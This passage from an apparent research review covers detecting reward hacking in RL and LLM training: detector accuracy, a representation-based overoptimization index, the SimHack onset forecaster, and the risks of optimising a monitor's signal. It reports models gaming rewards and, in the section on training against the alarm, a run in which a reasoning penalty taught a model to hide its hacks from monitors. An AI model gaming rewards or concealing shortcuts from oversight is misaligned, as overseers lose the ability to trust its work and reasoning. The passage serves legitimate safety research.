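*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026), a later version of Shihab and colleagues' work, reports 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall on 1,200 human-labelled language model outputs covering four tasks, two model sizes, two training methods and two judges. The warnings came before quality declined. Correlation tracking carried over directly from games to language models, but the researchers had to design new perturbations for each domain. The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall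 for stress tests on 2,156 episodes. The earlier version gave the same figures for the six detectors, so it is unclear how much of the result on games comes from the perturbations.

Precision also depends on how common hacking is in the test set. If half of the 1,200 outputs were hacks, the published figures imply that the detector flagged 27% of the sound ones. In a run where only 5% of responses are hacks, about 13% of its alarms would then be correct. Tracking the share of responses that such a detector flags is more useful than investigating each alarm. On these assumptions, that share would rise from 27% with no hacking to 38% when a fifth of responses are hacks, and the rise would be clear in a sample of 500 responses.

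InfoRM, a reward-modelling method from 2024, uses outliers in the reward model's internal representation as a sign of overoptimization. It trains the reward model to compress each response, keeping mainly the information that helps predict preferences. Overoptimized responses tend to lie far from the starting model's responses in this compressed space. The Cluster Separation Index measures this separation by grouping the policy's responses into clusters and adding up the distances from each cluster's centre to the starting model's nearest response, weighted by cluster size.

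The index is attractive for RLHF because it needs neither correct answers nor a judge. But a policy could also move away from the starting model because it has found a better way of answering. The evidence for the index is mainly that it jumps in runs where the responses go bad, which doesn't show how often it raises false alarms.

| Detector | Test | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six detectors together | 2,156 episodes in games and robotics | 81.7% | 21.6% of alarms |
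| Evaluator stress tests | 1,200 language model outputs | 78.6% | 25.8% of alarms |
| Rolling correlation and Regret Gap | One legal run, after the event | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cluster Separation Index | Curves from RLHF runs | No standard figure | No standard figure |
| Two declines in evaluation score | Simulated training curves | 99% | 1.5% of healthy runs |

The last row shows Zhang and colleagues' stopping rule. Its false-alarm figure is a percentage of healthy runs, while the others are percentages of alarms, so they can't be used to rank the methods. None of these figures shows how often a detector would have caught a failure in a real RLHF run in time.

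### Forecasting hacking before a run

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict before a run starts when hacking will take over. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. Their experiments use programming problems with verifiable rewards and two deliberate loopholes.

SimHack doesn't simulate the language model. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step it draws responses from those probabilities and then updates them:

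new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

The multiplier α makes existing behaviours more or less common, and β adds changes that don't depend on how common a behaviour already is. Both depend on the responses drawn, so a hack on one prompt can raise the chance of hacking on another. Deng and colleagues fit these effects to a few real runs, then simulate a new training recipe many times to get a range of onset dates.

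The growth rate of hacking can matter more than its starting rate. If we ignore β and assume that the odds of hacking grow by a constant factor each step, a policy that starts by hacking 5% of the time, with odds growing by 20% per step, takes 17 steps to reach 50%. One that starts at 1%, with odds growing by 50% per step, takes 12. Deng and colleagues also found that, in real runs, policies with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes reached onset later.

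They fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and tested it on eight new recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, each with 10 real runs. The simulator's error in predicting the median onset step was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset across recipes was 0.85. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the other five gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. That comparison somewhat understates how well real runs predict onset, because with only ten runs per recipe, an unusually late one in the first five is missing from the other five, which pushes the two medians apart.

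Deng and colleagues also used the forecasts to search for a safer order of training problems, and real runs with the order they chose went 96.6% longer before hacking began. Moving from easy to hard problems made hacking worse, and sampling more responses per prompt made it start earlier.

SimHack has no recall or false-alarm rate because it doesn't assess individual runs. It also needs a detector that already recognises the hack, and its new recipes use the same pool of prompts as the runs it learned from. It couldn't have forecast the goblins. Even where it works, a threshold of half the responses is late for a team that wants to stop a run at the first few hacked responses.

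### When training optimises the alarm

When a monitor works well, it is tempting to add it to the reward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the key passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

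Suppose the run began with 1,000 hacks and that their number grew in line with those features.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Unmentioned | 112 | 459 |

A monitor that counted hacking terms would show a 61% improvement, and one that looked for any mention of a hack would show 10%, even though the number of hacks rose by a quarter and the number of unmentioned hacks quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

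Entropy bonuses and length penalties also optimise a diagnostic, though there seems to be no direct test of how much less useful this makes it. Written reasoning describes the policy's conduct, so it can change while the conduct stays the same. Length and entropy are measured directly, so a policy that averages 300 tokens under a length penalty really is writing that much. But the conclusion an engineer would normally draw from that number becomes unreliable.

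Rising length can signal that the reward model rewards padding. A length penalty can hold length steady while the same reward model starts rewarding lists or confident phrasing, so a flat length curve is weak evidence that the model's behavior hasn't changed. When Meta trained a model on heart reactions, its tone changed but its average response length barely did.

A policy can earn an entropy bonus by using synonyms or adding noise, as well as by producing different solutions. Steady entropy under a bonus is therefore weak evidence that the answers still differ in substance.

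Reward spread can become uninformative in a similar way. To counter near-identical scores, Huang, Xia and colleagues update the reward model during the run with a loss that exaggerates the differences within each group. If this works as they intend, a healthy spread no longer shows that the responses are varied.

| What the run optimises | Curve that becomes less informative | What to measure instead |
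|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Token entropy | Distinct answers or methods per prompt |
| Length penalty | Response length | Reward at fixed length; skipped steps in the working |
| KL penalty | KL estimated from sampled tokens | KL over the full vocabulary |
| Larger score differences within a group | Reward spread | Variety of the responses, rated by a separate judge |
| Penalty on admitted shortcuts | Mentions of shortcuts | Tests that detect shortcuts in the solution itself |

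Entropy bonuses and length penalties can still be worth using, since they sometimes keep a run from failing. Feeding a detector's results back into training can also be worthwhile, and in the 2026 stress-test paper it raised the human win rate by 8.3 points. But a detector's accuracy before such feedback doesn't predict its accuracy afterwards, so the team has to label new responses and measure it again.

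Using a metric only to stop a run or choose a checkpoint is much safer than putting it in the reward. Picking the best of 20 checkpoints favours those whose scores overstate their quality, but that selection happens once, while a metric in the reward pushes the policy towards inflated scores at every update. At least one measure of quality should therefore stay out of the reward for the whole run, and the final checkpoint should be tested on fresh prompts.
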